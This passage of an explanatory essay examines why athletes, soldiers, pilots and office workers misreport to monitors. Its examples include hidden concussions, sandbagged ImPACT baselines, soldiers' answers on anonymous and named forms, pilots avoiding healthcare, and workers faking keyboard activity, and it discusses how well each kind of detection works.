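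Rugby players who had had a recognised concussion were 7.2 times as likely as other players to have hidden one. Part of that difference arises because players who have never been concussed have none to hide. The survey didn't collect dates, so it can't show whether a diagnosis makes players more likely to hide their next concussion.

Teammates seem to matter as well. Baer and colleagues found that athletes were more willing to report when they felt able to, when they believed other athletes reported, and when they thought that coaches, parents and teammates wanted them to. Batten, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Transformational Leadership, Psychological Safety, and Concussion Reporting Intentions in Team-Sport Athletes*, likewise found that social norms predicted intentions to report among 233 students at two Australian universities. In terms of the inequality, a player whose teammates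 expect her to carry on has more to lose by reporting. However, the full model built by Baer and colleagues explained only 14% of the variation in willingness.

### Does knowing more help?

*Concussion Symptom Underreporting* (Conway, Domingues and colleagues, 2020) tested the assumption that athletes will hide fewer concussions if they are taught what a concussion is and why it matters. The study's 156 athletes were about to start playing in the top division of American college sport, and most already knew a good deal about concussion. Those who knew more facts named more reasons why athletes might hide symptoms, but knowledge of the symptoms themselves made no difference to the number of reasons.

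The athletes were explaining why athletes in general keep quiet, so the result shows only that athletes can understand both the danger and the temptation, not that knowledge makes anyone hide an injury. *Factors Associated With Concussion Nondisclosure in Collegiate Student-Athletes* comes closer to measuring behaviour. Among 741 athletes, greater knowledge and pressure from coaches were both associated with having hidden a concussion. The link with knowledge could easily run the other way, since an athlete who has had several concussions will have learned about them and had more chances to hide one.

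Trials of concussion education are more informative because they measure people before and after teaching. Researchers published at least 22 such studies between 2014 and 2023, covering adolescent athletes, their parents or both. The teaching ranged from lectures and videos to a bingo game. Pooling the studies with usable data gives these average changes, in standard deviations:

| Outcome | Average improvement | 95% confidence interval |
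|---|---|---|
| Knowledge or awareness | 0.64 | 0.36 to 0.91 |
| Attitudes | 0.35 | 0.03 to 0.68 |
| Outcomes grouped as "reporting behaviour" | 0.53 | 0.22 to 0.84 |

Much of the apparent improvement in the last row is in attitudes and intentions rather than in actual reporting. In a trial of short safety talks before matches, 339 footballers aged 9 to 14 rated themselves as more likely to speak up afterwards. Other studies in the same category measured intentions, beliefs about reporting, or parents' readiness to encourage a child to report. Athletes' intentions can improve by half a standard deviation without athletes reporting any more headaches to the team doctor.

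Most of the studies also had no comparison group. People often do better on a quiz the second time, and someone who has just watched a film about brain injury knows which answers the researchers want. The gains can also fade, as they did for young hockey players who knew more immediately after watching a video but had lost the improvement two months later. A month after 256 older players received one of two videos or a handout, they believed underreporting was more common than they had thought before.

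Teaching can still help players who don't recognise a concussion, and by raising h it may persuade someone who was already close to reporting. But it doesn't change L. Consistent with this, Baer and colleagues found that athletes who thought they knew the symptoms well were more willing to report, but that the direct link disappeared once the analysis accounted for attitudes, social pressure and the athletes' confidence that they could report.

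### The medical cost of keeping quiet

A concussion temporarily disturbs the brain's metabolism and leaves it more vulnerable to another blow. Too much physical or mental exertion before the brain recovers is associated with worse and longer-lasting symptoms, and a second concussion soon after the first can have a considerably worse outcome. A player who hides her symptoms to avoid missing a match may therefore miss more matches than if she had reported them.

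The amount of harm that concealment causes is harder to establish. Jacks and colleagues found that former football players who had concealed a head injury were four times as likely to have had neurological symptoms soon afterwards, and 3.3 times as likely to have developed them later in life. Concealment may have contributed, but players with many head injuries have more opportunities to hide one and more injuries that could cause symptoms, and players with severe symptoms had more to conceal. A retrospective survey can't separate these explanations.

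Evidence for lasting harm from concussion is also weaker among amateurs and young players than news coverage might suggest. A coach who tells a squad that every hidden concussion leads to dementia may lose credibility with players who have hidden one and feel fine. Stressing the short-term risk is probably a better way to encourage players to report concussions.

### How a low first score hides a later injury

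Because players can deny their symptoms, many clinicians since the 1980s have used baseline testing, which is meant to be harder to fake. It compares an athlete's results after a suspected concussion with her preseason scores. The best-known version is Immediate Post-Concussion Assessment and Cognitive Testing, or ImPACT, a computer test of memory, reaction time and processing speed that takes about 25 minutes.

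Suppose a healthy player scores 80 on a memory test in August. In October she hits her head, and the next day she scores 68. The 12-point drop suggests that her brain hasn't recovered, so the staff keep her out. If she had deliberately underperformed in August and scored 72, the same October score would be a drop of only 4 points, which is a third of the real decline and could be normal variation between two sittings.

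Young athletes seem to know that they can lower their baseline scores. A parent interviewed for *Navigating uncertainty*, a study of what parents know about concussion management, described situations in which "people low ball it on purpose". Another worried that explaining how the test works would show athletes how to beat it. *Sports Concussions and Sandbagging*, by ImPACT Applications, the company that sells the test, recommends teaching athletes why a valid baseline matters. Both views are reasonable, but they conflict, because athletes can't understand why the baseline matters without learning that staff will compare it with their score after a suspected concussion.

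The company's other safeguards include clear instructions, fewer distractions and validity indicators. *Attention-Deficit/Hyperactivity Disorder as a Mediating Variable for Invalid Baseline Profiles* (Petrossian, Kelly and colleagues, 2025) lists the five automatic rules in the version studied, any one of which is enough to mark a baseline as invalid. One applies if the athlete gets less than 69% on learning a list of words, and another if she makes more than 30 errors on a task with X's and O's.

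These rules flag scores so low that a healthy person who is trying would rarely produce them. A sandbagger only needs to lower her score by about as much as a concussion would, and a drop from 80 to 72 makes her look like a slightly below-average test-taker.

### What happens when researchers tell people to fake

Researchers don't know which athletes' baselines are faked, so they have asked volunteers to fake them and counted how many the test flagged. The most encouraging figure comes from a 2012 experiment by Erdal, who told college athletes to do badly on a repeat baseline. *Sandbagging Baseline Test Performance on ImPACT* (Schatz and Glatts, 2013) reports that 89% of them were detected.

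Schatz and Glatts told one group to fake low scores without guidance and coached another in how to do it. The automatic rules flagged 60% of the uncoached fakers and 75% of the coached ones, so the coaching evidently didn't help. Adding rules based on other scores in the test raised these figures to 95% and 100%.

Raab, Peak and Knoderer report the least encouraging result in *Half of Purposeful Baseline Sandbaggers Undetected by ImPACT's Embedded Invalidity Indicators* (2019). They randomly assigned 77 people either to try their best or to sandbag. ImPACT's automatic rules flagged none of the 37 who tried their best and 20 of the 40 who sandbagged. The word-memory rule caught 40% of the sandbaggers, a letter-memory rule caught 35%, and the other three rules each caught 15% or fewer.

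Differences in how far the volunteers lowered their scores probably explain much of the gap between 89% and 50%. Butler University, where Raab and Peak did their research, reports that the test flagged people who scored far below the honest group and missed those who did, in Peak's words, "bad, but not too bad". The rules will therefore look good in an experiment whose volunteers exaggerate too much. The choice of rules matters too, as the jump from 60% to 95% shows.

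Chance explains some of the difference between these detection rates. Raab and colleagues had only 40 sandbaggers, so their result fits a true detection rate anywhere from about 35% to 65%. That range includes the 60% that Schatz and Glatts found, but 89% is well outside it.

Real athletes may be harder to catch than these volunteers, because they have a reason to avoid scoring suspiciously low and can ask older teammates what worked. Petrossian and colleagues also cite a survey of athletic trainers, who provide much of the medical care in American school and college sport. In it, 94.7% of trainers gave baseline tests, but only 51.9% checked whether the results were valid. If the software flags half of sandbaggers and about half of trainers read the flags, a sandbagger's chance of being caught is roughly one in four.

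Researchers have tried to improve the rules. In an experiment described by Medical Xpress (2017), the researcher Higgins had 54 high-school athletes take the test twice, once honestly and once while sandbagging subtly. She combined the four subtests on which the two performances differed most into an equation, which identified every sandbagged test and correctly passed more than 90% of the honest ones. But an equation will usually do well on the athletes whose scores were used to create it, so its results on other athletes are a better measure of its accuracy.

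### Flags on honest athletes

Henry Ford Health's *Baseline Concussion Testing Often Reveals Invalid Result* (2018) describes a much larger study, of 7,897 athletes aged 10 to 21 who took ImPACT as part of an ordinary concussion programme. The researchers applied four sets of validity rules to the same scores:

| Set of rules | Share of athletes who failed |
|---|---|
| The test's automatic rules | 6.4% |
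| Looser "red flags" from the test's manual | 31.8% |
| Higgins's equation | 34.9% |
| The extra rules of Schatz and Glatts | 47.6% |
| At least one of the four | 55.7% |

The last row does not show the share of athletes who cheat. If Higgins's equation flagged every sandbagger and 10% of honest athletes, as in her experiment, a failure rate of 34.9% would mean that about 28% of these athletes had sandbagged. The same calculation for the 10-year-olds, 62.9% of whom failed, gives 59%. It is hard to believe that most 10-year-olds deliberately lowered their scores in case they had a head injury later in the season.

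The share of athletes who failed at least one set of rules also fell with age, from 83.6% of 10-year-olds to 29.2% of 21-year-olds. The researchers didn't find the increase they had expected among college-age athletes, who have more to gain from a low baseline. A simpler explanation for the youngest group is that some of the rules use the same cutoff for everyone. One rule fails any athlete who scores below 25 for processing speed, but the average 10-year-old boy in the study scored 23.7, so a typical boy of that age would fail.

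Attention disorders are another innocent cause of invalid baselines among older athletes. Petrossian and colleagues analysed 39,140 baselines from American college athletes and military cadets. The automatic rules had marked 672 of them, or 1.7%, as invalid. Participants who said a doctor had diagnosed them with attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) had 57% lower odds of a valid result. These figures imply that the rules flagged about 3.7% of participants with ADHD and 1.6% of the rest.

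Athletes with ADHD were more than twice as likely to fail, presumably because the test demands sustained attention. The study doesn't rule out that these athletes sandbag more often, but it gives no evidence that they do. Only about 65 of the 672 flags were for athletes with ADHD, so the disorder explains a small part of the total. Petrossian and colleagues list other common causes, including misread instructions, tiredness, horseplay and confusing left with right.

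Poverty may also contribute to invalid baseline results. *Experiences of Adversity and Validity of Baseline Concussion Testing* (2024) linked the baselines of 6,495 young athletes in and around Cleveland, Ohio, to public records. Those whose families had received food or cash assistance within five years of the test had 45% lower odds of a valid result, after adjustment for ADHD and other differences. Children who had been poor only before age six did about as well as children who had never been poor. The researchers couldn't distinguish deliberate underperformance from honest low scores, and a trainer reviewing a single flagged athlete is unlikely to be able to either.

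The flags also give a rough upper limit on crude sandbagging. If the automatic rules catch half of sandbaggers, and all 672 flagged college athletes and cadets were faking, about 3.4% of the sample sandbagged the way Raab's volunteers did. Yet Butler University mentions a 2017 study in which nearly a third of athletes hadn't given their best effort on tests of this kind. Most of those athletes may have just been bored, or they may have lowered their scores so modestly that the rules missed nearly all of them. These explanations have very different consequences for a team doctor, but flag counts don't show which is right.

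Stricter rules would catch more of the subtle fakers but also flag more honest athletes. If 100 of 1,000 athletes sandbag, a lenient rule that catches half the sandbaggers and flags 2% of the honest athletes produces 68 flags, of which 50 are correct. A strict rule that catches 95% of the sandbaggers and flags 30% of the honest athletes produces 365 flags, of which 270 are for honest athletes.

The strict rule might still be worth using if a flag leads only to a second test in a quieter room, but it would be indefensible as grounds for punishment. According to *Frequency of low ImPACT scores among adolescent and young adult student-athletes* (2024), newer versions of ImPACT flag performance below the 5th percentile for an athlete's age and sex. This is fairer to a 10-year-old, but it will still flag some honest athletes who score in the bottom 5%.

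### Comparing players with other people

Clinicians could compare an athlete's score after an injury with the normal range for healthy people her age instead of with her own baseline. She can't lower that range, because it comes from other people's results, but scores vary a great deal among healthy people.

Suppose healthy athletes average 80 on a memory test, and their true abilities vary with a standard deviation of 8. Each sitting adds random variation with a standard deviation of 4, and a concussion takes off 12 points. If the staff set each method's cutoff so that it wrongly flags 5% of healthy athletes who took an honest baseline, the methods perform as follows:

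| Score after injury compared with | Concussed athletes flagged |
|---|---|
| The athlete's own honest baseline | 68% |
| Her own baseline, lowered by 8 points | 17% |
| The population average | 38% |

Population norms detect concussions much better than a deliberately lowered baseline does, but much worse than an honest one. In this example, norms would catch more concussions overall than individual baselines only if at least about six in ten athletes lowered their scores on purpose. Norms are also less reliable for athletes whose normal scores are far from average. A player who normally scores 95 can lose 12 points and still look above average, while a healthy player who normally scores 65 looks injured.

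The result depends heavily on how consistently people score from one sitting to the next. This consistency is called reliability and ranges from 0 to 1; in the example it is 0.8. When staff simply subtract one score from another, the difference includes the random variation of both sittings. If reliability is below 0.5, that extra variation outweighs the benefit of knowing the athlete's own starting point, and norms are more accurate even when everyone is honest. Over a year, the reliability of ImPACT's various scores has ranged from 0.22 to 0.85, so the personal baseline may be worth keeping for some scores but not others.

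*Using concurrent gait and cognitive assessments to identify impairments after concussion* reports that specialists once saw baseline testing as the "cornerstone" of concussion evaluation, partly for its intuitive appeal. But according to *The utility of post-concussion neuropsychological data in identifying cognitive change* (2012), nobody had yet tested empirically how useful it was. An international group of specialists who met in Berlin in 2016 concluded that baseline tests can help, but that the evidence didn't justify making them mandatory.

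Norms can also disadvantage honest athletes from groups that tend to score low. A healthy player with ADHD might fall below the normal range and stay out longer than she needs to. Petrossian and colleagues suggest separate norms or adjusted validity cutoffs for people with a confirmed diagnosis. Confirmation matters because a player could otherwise claim to have ADHD to face a lower standard after an injury, and the comparison would again depend on what she reported about herself.

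## Wellness and health questionnaires answered by people with something to lose

An athlete who wants to lower her concussion baseline usually gets one chance before the season, but she can mislead staff on a daily wellness form every morning. Saw, Main and Gastin (2015), in *Impact of Sport Context and Support*, cite a survey in which 84% of high-performance sports in Australia and New Zealand used some form of self-report. In the product they studied, athletes rated their mood, sleep quality, hours of sleep, energy, muscle readiness and appetite on five-point sliders, and the software could send reminders and draw graphs.

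Over 16 weeks, team athletes whose coach or sports programme supported the questionnaire made 84% of the expected entries, while those without that support made 8%. The supported athletes said they filled it in mainly for the benefit of the coach or programme. A club that wants athletes to respond therefore needs a coach who cares about their answers, and that coach often also picks the team.

### Shading one morning or every morning

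Many systems compare a player with her own average, which protects them against exaggeration that stays the same from day to day. The player from the opening section usually averages 7.0 out of 10, with a standard deviation of 0.8, and the software flags any score below 6.2. If she adds a point to every answer every day, her usual average becomes 8.0 and the threshold rises to 7.2. On a bad morning, when her honest answers would average 5.8, she reports 6.8 and the software still flags her.

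Occasional exaggeration works much better. If she is honest for weeks and then adds half a point on the morning before a final, she reports 6.3 and escapes the flag. One athlete McCall and colleagues interviewed described doing something like this when a big game was coming up and their hamstrings were sore: "I'll probably want to water it down a bit".

Inflating her score on every bad morning gets harder, because the low scores disappear from her record, which raises her average and makes her scores seem to vary less. If her average rises to 7.1 and her standard deviation falls to 0.4, the threshold for a flag rises to 6.7, and she has to add almost a full point to a true score of 5.8 to avoid one. So the method gives some protection against habitual inflation, but very little against a rare, well-timed lie.

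A player who wants an easier session can report feeling worse than they do. One experienced athlete told McCall and colleagues that he or she was old enough to know that the staff would not impose extra running because of an answer, which suggests that some younger players fear they will. Staff can't use a single adjustment to correct the scores when some players overstate their wellness and others understate it. If five players in a squad of ten add a point and the other five subtract one, the average is still correct even though every score is wrong.

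### What athletes tell interviewers

Four of the eight athletes Saw and colleagues studied at a national sporting institute admitted withholding the truth at times because they didn't want to look "unprofessional" or "lacking motivation". Most of the nine women from sprint water sports whom Neupert and colleagues interviewed said they answered honestly. McCall and colleagues set these two studies side by side, but the findings conflict less than they seem to, since an athlete can be honest on most mornings and lie on a few. Both samples are also very small. Even if the eight athletes had been a random sample, which they weren't, four out of eight would be consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 16% to 84%.

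McCall and colleagues interviewed 11 world-class team-sport players, including winners of the football World Cup and the Super Bowl. The interviewers took notes instead of recording because they thought such well-known athletes would speak more freely that way.

Most of the athletes were willing to be honest at first, and the staff's behaviour then made them more or less honest. One described staff who used players' answers at the end of a season to make the staff look good and the athlete look lazy. Another trusted the national team's coach with honest answers but would ask whether the club would see them. A third said players might expect to miss training or a match depending on what they wrote.

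Others gave misleading answers because nothing happened when they told the truth. One said, "If you don't react to the questionnaires, then I'm done", and promised to tell the truth to anybody who acted on it. The inequality in the second section includes what a player loses by reporting a problem but omits what she can gain from an honest report, such as a session adjusted to how she feels. Staff who ignore the answers remove that benefit, but the player may still suspect that somebody will bring up a low score when her contract is up for renewal.

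Many athletes can't tell how much they have to lose. Coventry, Timler and colleagues (2023) interviewed 13 elite Australian athletes for *I lied a little bit*. The athletes did not know who had access to their data, knew little about how staff used it and often got minimal feedback. When Saw and colleagues asked athletes who looked at their answers, some had no idea and others named only a few of the staff who could see them. A cautious athlete will probably answer as if the head coach reads everything.

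Coventry and colleagues also found athletes filling in missed days afterwards, because the system was burdensome and had repeated technical problems. These athletes may not intend to mislead anyone, but if an athlete fills in Tuesday's entry on Sunday, nobody can use it to spot a problem on Tuesday, even if she remembers the day accurately.

These interviews are good evidence of why athletes misreport, but they can't show how often it happens, and the people who agree to talk may be unusual. McCall and colleagues, for example, recruited through their own professional network, and six of the 18 athletes they invited did not take part.

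### Soldiers with and without their names on the form

To measure how much information questionnaires lose when respondents have something at stake, researchers need people to answer the same questions with and without their names attached. Studies in two armies come close to this.

American soldiers returning from a deployment complete a routine health assessment, and their answers go into their medical records. In 2008 the army doctor Christopher Warner and colleagues also invited 2,500 members of an infantry brigade leaving Iraq to answer an anonymous survey that repeated the routine questions on depression, post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) and suicidal thoughts. According to Psychiatric News' *Soldiers Refrain From Revealing MH Problems*, 1,712 took part.

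Fear, Seddon and colleagues (2012), in *Does anonymity increase the reporting of mental health symptoms?*, made a smaller but tidier comparison among British personnel in Iraq. They alternately handed out two versions of a questionnaire, one with spaces for a name, service number and address, and one without. Of the 612 people they approached, 611 completed a questionnaire.

| | With names | Anonymous | Ratio |
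|---|---|---|---|
| US: depression or PTSD | 4.2% | 12.1% | 2.9 |
| US: suicidal thoughts | 1.2% | 4.7% | 3.9 |
| US: worry about family conflict | 5.4% | 8.6% | 1.6 |
| UK: probable PTSD | 1.7% | 4.8% | 2.8 |
| UK: common mental disorders | 18.1% | 22.9% | 1.3 |

If the anonymous American figures are right for the whole brigade, the routine form identified only about 35% of the soldiers whose anonymous answers would have pointed to depression or PTSD. Soldiers with problems may have been more willing to take the anonymous survey, which would exaggerate the gap, but this can't explain all of the difference. About 207 of the survey's 1,712 participants screened positive. Even if nobody else in the brigade had either condition, those 207 would be 5.9% of the 3,502 soldiers who took the routine screen, still more than the 4.2% it found.

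Many soldiers believed that admitting to a problem would delay their journey home, and some answered accordingly. A former army psychiatrist told Psychiatric News that such delays were never army policy. Others worried about their careers, or about what superiors and fellow soldiers would think. The psychiatrist also pointed out that where mental health clinics have a separate waiting room, sitting in it reveals a soldier's diagnosis.

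The British result is more surprising, because the researchers had removed most of the practical consequences of reporting symptoms. They promised both groups that commanders would not see individual answers and that nobody would be referred for care. Yet people were less likely to report PTSD symptoms on a form with their name on it. Worry about reputation may explain this better than worry about career. About 41% of each group agreed that a mental health problem would affect their career, but 47% of the anonymous group said it would make them seem weak, compared with 34% of those who gave their names.

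The PTSD comparison rests on only 20 people, 15 of whom answered anonymously, so the true difference could be much smaller or larger than threefold. The difference for common mental disorders could be due to chance. Fear and colleagues find that contrast puzzling and suggest that service personnel may see a traumatic stress disorder as a greater sign of weakness.

Unlike those two studies, *Low validity of self-report in identifying recent mental health diagnosis* compared answers with diagnoses, for American service members deployed to Afghanistan in 2007. Before leaving, they reported whether they had sought counselling or care for their mental health in the past year. Only 48.2% of those with a recent mental health diagnosis in their medical records said they had. In a group of 10,000, about 420 would have had such a diagnosis, and about 218 of them would have denied seeking care.

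Some may have forgotten, or may not have thought of a visit to a doctor as mental health care. But those who meant to conceal their care were hiding something the military already had on file, which was a reasonable risk if they thought nobody would compare the form with the file.

### Pilots who stay away from doctors

Pilots need a medical certificate to fly. *Aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance due to fear for aeromedical certificate loss* (Hoffman, 2023) explains that a pilot who discloses a new symptom at a routine examination risks losing the ability to fly, temporarily or permanently. Hoffman and six other physicians published a survey of American pilots in 2022. According to *Embracing the Principles of Preventative Medicine* (2023), from the airline pilots' union ALPA, 2,111 of the pilots surveyed (56.1%) had avoided health care, mainly for fear of losing the certificate, and 994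 (26.8%) had at times misrepresented or withheld information for similar reasons.

The second figure could include answers on a family doctor's form as well as the regulator's, because the survey statement, as General Aviation News (2023) gives it, concerned any "written healthcare questionnaire". The respondents were volunteers who answered online, and many flew privately, so neither figure gives a rate for airline pilots. Fear of losing the certificate does not seem limited to the United States. In *Multinational comparison study of aircraft pilot healthcare avoidance behaviour*, 55% of 1,405 Canadian pilots reported avoiding care, almost the same share as in the American survey.

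Avoiding care may be worse for a monitor than lying. A pilot who sees a doctor about her low mood gets a diagnosis, which she must then declare or hide. If she stays away, she goes untreated and can truthfully report no diagnosis or treatment. A check against medical records would have exposed the soldiers who left out a diagnosis, but it would find no discrepancy in her form.

In 2015 a Germanwings copilot who had not told his airline about his severe depression deliberately crashed an airliner. The crash prompted *Mental health of airline pilots in France* (Percheron, Prouvost-Keller and colleagues, 2025), an anonymous survey of members of the main French pilots' union. Of the 1,220 pilots included, 346 said they had kept psychological symptoms from the aviation medical examiner, the doctor who decides whether they may fly, for fear of losing their certificate. The paper reports this as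 28.3%, but 248 pilots skipped the question, and the share was 36% among those who answered.

The survey also included a standard questionnaire on anxiety, and the pilots with the worst scores hid the most:

| Anxiety score | Answered the question on hiding symptoms | Had hidden symptoms |
|---|---|---|
| No symptoms | 693 | 27% |
| Suspected disorder | 155 | 50% |
| "Confirmed" disorder | 122 | 68% |

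Part of this trend is unavoidable, because a pilot who has never been anxious has no anxiety to hide. But if the last row describes current symptoms, an examiner who relied on asking would have learned about at most a third of the pilots with high anxiety scores. Those scores come from a short questionnaire and are not diagnoses, despite the label. Only about a fifth of the union's members responded, and pilots with a grievance about medical examinations may have been more likely to respond than others.

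In the previous year, 179 of the pilots had sought help for psychological reasons. Of these, 114 had seen a psychiatrist or psychologist, but only 21 had gone to an aviation medical examiner or occupational physician.

The danger to passengers and other people is hard to measure. *Duty of Notification and Aviation Safety* attributes 5% of the fatal accidents in American general aviation (mostly private and business flying) in 2015 to health problems that pilots had not reported. The estimate is probably too low, since crash investigators can't always establish whether a pilot was impaired.

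### The changing American rules

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has been reducing what pilots stand to lose by disclosing mental health conditions. *FAA updates mental health certification guidance*, from AOPA, an association of private pilots and aircraft owners, describes a change that lets medical examiners issue some certificates without FAA review. The change covers pilots with up to two diagnoses of uncomplicated anxiety, depression or a related condition, provided they have taken no psychiatric medication for two years and meet other requirements.

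In 2026 the FAA also told examiners to focus on a pilot's underlying condition and not to treat talk therapy as a concern in itself. NBAA (2026), which represents business aviation, says that pilots in therapy are now much more likely to leave the examiner's office with a certificate, but *AVweb's FAA Adds Mental Health Counseling Guidance To AME Guide* describes the accompanying guidance as extra information within much the same certification system.

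Under the FAA's *AASI for Anxiety, Depression, and Related Conditions PATH* (2026), an examiner can renew a pilot's certificate once an FAA physician has made the first decision. This helps pilots whose condition the FAA already knows about more than those deciding whether to mention one. If a pilot later reports a new psychiatric symptom, or an old one for the first time, the examiner must refer the case back to the FAA. A first admission therefore still brings delay and uncertainty, and pilots have the most reason to stay silent at that point.

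Congress may go further. In September 2026 the Senate unanimously passed the John A. Hauser Mental Health in Aviation Act (Ryan, 2026, *Senate Passes Pilot Mental Health Bill*). The bill would give the FAA 18 months to update its medical certification rules and authorise up to $15 million a year through fiscal 2028, partly to train more examiners and shorten the queue for reviews. Pilots can lose months of flying while they wait, even if the FAA eventually clears them. The House had passed its own version a year earlier, but it had to act again on the Senate's changes before the bill could reach the president.

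### What athletes, soldiers and pilots have in common

Any of these people can lose a place or a career by answering honestly, and nobody else can easily check what they say. They also seldom control who reads their answers. Coventry's athletes were troubled by not knowing who read theirs, but a pilot knows that her examiner will read the form, and she hesitates for that reason. Confidentiality can help only if it keeps the answers from people who could use them against her.

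People in ordinary jobs hide things too. *Disclosure in Online vs. Face-to-Face Occupational Health Screenings* surveyed staff at Belgian hospitals, from cleaners to physicians, about what they would tell an occupational health service. Depending on the problem, 6% to 14% intended to withhold information, and 26% intended to conceal at least one thing. Only about 28% of eligible staff took part, and they reported what they intended to do, not what they had done, so the figures are a poor measure of how much the service misses.

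Faking bad may also be a problem outside sport. In *Medical and Welfare Officers beliefs about post-deployment screening for mental health disorders*, some of the British officers interviewed expected service personnel to mask symptoms, but also to give misleading answers that would produce false positives. The comparisons between named and anonymous forms can't detect exaggeration separately from concealment. If some soldiers exaggerated on the named form, even more must have concealed symptoms to produce the gap.

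### What a club would lose by not asking

Despite all this faking, athletes' ratings carry a good deal of information, which is the best argument against dropping the questionnaire and relying on instruments. McCall and colleagues cite evidence that the ratings reflect training load more sensitively and consistently than objective measures do. Saw, Kellmann and colleagues (2016), in *Athlete Self-Report Measures in Research and Practice*, report that mood, perceived stress and recovery, and symptoms of stress all respond to short-term changes in load. The ratings could not do this if athletes routinely entered the same number or made up their answers.

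That evidence comes from established questionnaires, but clubs often prefer short ones of their own. Even a good questionnaire may be too imprecise for decisions about one person. Saw, Kellmann and colleagues suggest such decisions may need a reliability of at least 0.9, but the well-known questionnaire they use as an example reaches 0.79 over short periods.

Tracking training load is also easier than finding a player who is hiding something. If 22 members of a squad honestly report more fatigue after a hard week and three pretend to be fresh, the squad's ratings will still follow its training closely, even though those three may be the players the staff most need to find. Evidence that ratings follow load also doesn't show that players are frank about other things, such as the family troubles and travel that one of McCall's athletes mentioned.

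Still, distorted answers can be much better than none. In the hypothetical league from the second section, 40 of 100 injured people hid their symptoms. The monitor caught only 10% of those 40, but it found 58 injuries overall. If it would catch about 10% of all injuries without honest reports, abolishing the questionnaire would cut the total it finds from 58 to about 10.

The staff would do better to keep asking, but to give more weight to answers that admit a problem than to answers that deny one. On the American pre-deployment form, people with a recent diagnosis were over 41 times as likely as others to say they had sought care, so a yes was highly informative, even though more than half of those with a diagnosis said no. Likewise, if a player who wants to play on Saturday says she is exhausted, her answer is worth acting on, but the staff learn much less if she says she feels fine.

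## Workers who fake the activity that software measures

When an employer tracks a worker's laptop, software logs her typing, her cursor movements and the programs she opens, instead of relying on answers she gives in a morning form. She can fake this activity too, using a gadget that InvestmentNews found on sale for less than $20.

This kind of tracking is common. Scientific American's *Bosses are using AI to spy on employees' productivity* reports that employers now record keystrokes per minute, the length and content of phone calls, and workers' physical location. It also cites a 2022 *New York Times* investigation, which found that eight of the ten largest private employers in the United States tracked individual workers' productivity, often in real time.

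### How key presses become a score

Each time a worker presses a key or moves the mouse, the computer's operating system receives a signal. Tracking software can count these signals and time the gaps between them. If a gap lasts longer than a set limit, usually a few minutes, the software marks the worker as idle. A simple activity score is the share of logged-in time that wasn't idle. Many products also record which programs and websites are open. Workplace chat programs use a similar timer to change the dot beside a worker's name from green to yellow.

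Suppose a company divides an eight-hour day into 96 five-minute blocks. It counts any block with at least one key press or cursor movement as active, and flags anyone active in fewer than 60% of blocks.

| What the worker does | Hours worked | Active blocks | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writes emails and reports all day | 7.5 | 86 | 90% |
| Spends half the day on the phone or reading on paper | 7.5 | 46 | 48% (flagged) |
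| Works for two hours and leaves a cursor mover running all day | 2 | 96 | 100% |

A cursor mover, also called a mouse jiggler, shifts the pointer every few seconds. Some plug into a USB port, and the computer treats them as an ordinary mouse. Others are small turntables that sit under a real mouse, so the computer has no unusual device or program to detect. The operating system gets the same signal whether a hand or a motor moves the mouse, so the monitoring software correctly counts 96 active blocks, but it is a mistake to treat those blocks as work.

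If the worker who was on the phone also buys a mouse mover, her score rises to 100%. Her activity record is then identical to that of the person who worked for two hours, although she did nearly four times as much work.

The inequality from the second section applies here with h set to zero, because keeping a cursor moving doesn't risk anyone's health the way hiding a headache risks a footballer's. An employee therefore gains by faking when L > d(L + F) + c. Suppose she would lose 10 if her idle time showed and a further 80 if she were dismissed for faking, and she finds the pretence as unpleasant as losing 1. She will fake only if she thinks the chance of discovery is below 10%. A harsh penalty can therefore deter a lot of faking even when detection is poor, as long as employees believe that somebody is checking.

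### Dismissals at a bank and in the police

In May 2024 the American bank Wells Fargo fired more than a dozen people from its wealth and investment management unit. Bloomberg Law's *Wells Fires Over a Dozen for 'Simulation of Keyboard Activity'* (2024) quotes the reason the bank gave to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, which oversees American brokers: "simulation of keyboard activity creating impression of active work". InvestmentNews noted that the filings did not make clear whether the employees were working from home.

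British police forces have disciplined people for "key jamming", or weighing down a key so that a computer stays active. One detective in Durham did it 38 times over 12 days in the winter of 2024–25. HR Grapevine's *Ex-detective caught faking work by 'key jamming' while WFH* (2025) reports the finding that he spent 45 of his 85 logged-in hours pretending to work, or nearly four hours a day. He resigned before the hearing, which ruled that he would otherwise have been dismissed.

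The largest known investigation is at Greater Manchester Police, whose anti-corruption unit served misconduct papers on 26 officers, staff and contractors in September 2025 after looking for abnormal keystrokes on the force's devices. The force stopped them from working at home while it investigated, and said it would also speak to their line managers. The total later rose to 28. About Manchester's *Four GMP workers sacked over working from home scam* carries the force's announcement that it had dismissed four staff members, each of whom had spent "thousands of minutes" purporting to work. But the force's own table of outcomes for that December lists only one of its four key-jamming cases as a dismissal, and the other three as people who would have been dismissed if they had still worked there.

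Greater Manchester Police said in response to a freedom of information request in January 2026 that they had dismissed nobody for key jamming before 2025. Probably nobody had looked for it, though the practice may have been new to the force. The Manchester investigation began with a tip-off, according to the law firm didlaw's summary, *Police sacks 50 keyboard jammers who faked working from home*. An employee who jammed a key in 2023 could reasonably have put the chance of being caught close to zero.

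These cases are a poor guide to how common faking is, because they come from employers that have to disclose them. American brokerages must tell their regulator why they dismissed a broker, and British police forces publish the results of misconduct hearings. An ordinary company can dismiss someone for faking activity without telling anyone. Companies that sell monitoring software publish surveys about faking, but they profit from alarming numbers, so their figures are at best a reason to investigate further.

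The cases also overrepresent clumsy fakers. Holding down a key produces a long run of identical presses that no typist would make. This satisfies a rule that sets only a minimum level of activity, but it is easy to spot when somebody checks for unusually high counts. Avon and Somerset's police force noticed one sergeant this way because she had three to eight times as many keystrokes as colleagues in similar roles. A turntable that nudges the mouse now and then would have left her count looking normal. Volunteers who faked a concussion baseline went undetected in much the same way, by scoring badly but not implausibly badly.

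An Avon and Somerset Police sergeant used the corner of a picture frame to hold down keys on her laptop during most of her shifts in April and May 2024. According to the force's *Sgt X dismissed without notice after gross misconduct ruling* (2026), she said she did it to stop the laptop going to sleep, so that she could monitor calls on a separate screen during a difficult time in her personal life. The panel found gross misconduct, and the head of the force's professional standards department said she had made it appear that she was working when she was not. Nobody could have told from the keystrokes alone which account was true, because a held-down key produces the same log whether or not she was monitoring calls. Records of how she had dealt with the calls would have been much better evidence.

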